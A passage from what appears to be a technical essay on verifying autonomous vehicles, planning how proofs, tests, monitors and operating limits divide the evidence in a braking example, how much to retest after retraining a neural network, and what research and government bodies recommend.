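The calculations cannot tell engineers which assumptions to worry about. A plan could proceed as follows.

1. List the proof's assumptions, including those about the sensors, the specification and the tools, and estimate the share of demands that the proof covers.
2. Rank each assumption by the harm it would cause if false and by how much doubt there is about it.
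3. Assign it to a proof, a test, a runtime monitor or an operating limit.
4. Divide the permitted failure rate among the remaining risks and calculate the number of tests for each.
5. Keep some tests for behaviour that is supposedly proved.
6. After every change, decide which results still hold and repeat the affected steps.

For step 2, engineers can use a common definition of risk, the severity of a failure multiplied by its probability. Farrell and colleagues include this among ten criteria that they scored from 0 to 5 to compare autonomous systems. They stress that the scores are subjective. Any ranking of assumptions is also subjective, so it makes sense for two people to rank them separately and discuss the differences.

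Tests are most useful when the result is uncertain and could change what the engineers do, so the most doubtful assumption does not always need the most testing. Engineers already know that brakes are weaker on wet roads, for example, and don't need thousands of observations to confirm it. When they know an assumption fails, they need to set an operating limit or change the design.

For the car in the braking example, the assignments might look like this.

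| Assumption | Harm if false | Doubt | Assigned to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The brakes achieve 8 m/s² on dry roads | Severe | Moderate | Hard stops on the real car |
| The brakes achieve 8 m/s² on wet roads | Severe | Known to be false | A limit of 14 m/s, with a rain sensor as monitor |
| The network reports obstacles in time | Severe | High | Tests in the region of uncertainty |
| Every report reaches the brakes | Severe | Low | Proof of the communication software |
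| The obstacle stands still | Severe | High | A new proof for moving obstacles, or a limit to roads without them |
| The car's computer gives nearly the same network outputs as the verified version | Varies | Low | Replay of recorded images |

Some assignments add assumptions to the list, such as the reliability of the rain sensor.

For step 5, suppose testers set aside 300 tests for demands that the proof covers. If the proof is wrong about 1% of these demands, the tests have a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. If it is wrong about 1 in 10,000, the chance is 3%. The 300 tests can therefore reveal a serious mistake but cannot replace the 57,000 observations.

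Some of these tests should be random, in case the mistake is somewhere nobody suspects. The others can concentrate on demands where an assumption has little margin, such as an approach at 17 m/s on a damp road, because one failure there is more informative than many passes.

### Repeating the plan after retraining

Retraining changes the network, so every test of the old network in the region becomes doubtful. In the braking example, however, the proof outside the region holds whatever the network outputs, and the observations of the brakes remain valid because retraining does not change the brakes. This advantage of the method appears only when engineers test more than one version of the network.

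If engineers test the whole system at random, each new version needs 30,000 tests. With the stricter equal split, they make 70,000 observations once and then run 3,700 tests for each version. Three versions take 90,000 tests with random testing and about 81,000 observations and tests combined with the split. The split therefore takes less work from the third version on, even if an observation takes as much work as a test. This advantage disappears if engineers also change the braking software, because the region and the assumptions may then change.

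Results from the old network can still count as evidence for the new one if there is good reason to believe that the new one is at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many more miles the new version needs, depending on how confident assessors are that it is no worse. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim in the earlier table. The new version then needs no further miles if assessors are certain, about 19 million if they are 99% confident, and about 170 million if they are 80% confident.

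The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that the old version needed from the start. Zhao and colleagues explain that assessors had 90% confidence that the old version met its target, but for the new version they believe only that it is probably no worse than the old one. A few percentage points of doubt about retraining can therefore require more miles than the original test programme.

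Retraining until a network passes raises the chance of accepting one that fails too often. A network whose failure rate is just above the limit has about a 5% chance of passing. If a team produces 20 such networks and runs a fresh set of tests on each, there is about a 64% chance that at least one passes. The team should count the unsuccessful attempts and require stronger evidence after each one. It should also use new test scenes each time, because a network trained on the previous one's failures may have learned only those scenes.

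Deciding what to repeat is a task in itself when a system has many claims. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) propose a way to organise it in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*. Their example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops when it passes another. Engineers link each claim about the robot to its evidence, the cost of renewing that evidence and, where relevant, a monitor.

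Abeywickrama and colleagues propose classifying each affected claim as valid, invalid or uncertain after an update or a repeated alarm. They would then rank the invalid and uncertain claims by the cost of new evidence and their importance for safety, and assign each to a proof, a simulation or a manual review. So far they have carried out only the design stage, in which a program updates part of the safety argument when a verification result changes. Whether the scheme reduces the work after a real update is unknown.

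### What institutions recommend

Research and government bodies support combining proofs with tests, but they give little guidance on how much testing remains. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, reviewed the testing of autonomous systems for a meeting of American and British officials. In the review, *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018) described how to combine formal methods with testing or runtime monitoring as an open research question. They also warned that any change to a verified system could invalidate its proofs unless engineers repeated the verification.

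Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020), in *Assured Autonomy*, summarise a series of workshops that came closer to a division of labour. They suggest that engineers may be able to prove properties of the control software, while the evidence for a neural network that interprets sensor data has to be statistical. They want to use verification results to guide a reduction in testing. They also recommend that designers treat the first verification as provisional and "continually re-validate the assumptions", which matches the last step of the plan above.

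The US Department of Defense wrote its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) for government test teams. The summary states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can alter the output. The department recommends formal methods as a complement to physical tests and wants testers to join a project early. This would help with the plan above, because testers could ask for logs of the assumptions before engineers finish the car.

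In June 2026, Farrell and colleagues still described how to combine results from different techniques as an open question. They ask how many tests are enough, and whether engineers can combine confidence from a proof and from a test into a single figure. Engineers can use the calculations with q, p and d to answer this only when they can express every doubt as a failure rate. No one knows how often specifications omit a requirement, for example, so doubt about the specification has no obvious place in the formula.

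Farrell and colleagues also ask whether two techniques have checked the same property. In the braking example, the proof might cover "the car stops before the obstacle", while the test software records a failure only if the car touches the obstacle at more than 1 m/s. The two results should then not be added together. In one project they describe, a robot had to hand table legs to a person, but only when the person's gaze, hand position and grip were right. The team compared the results of formal verification, simulation and experiments with the physical robot, and used the results of each to correct the models or requirements of the others.
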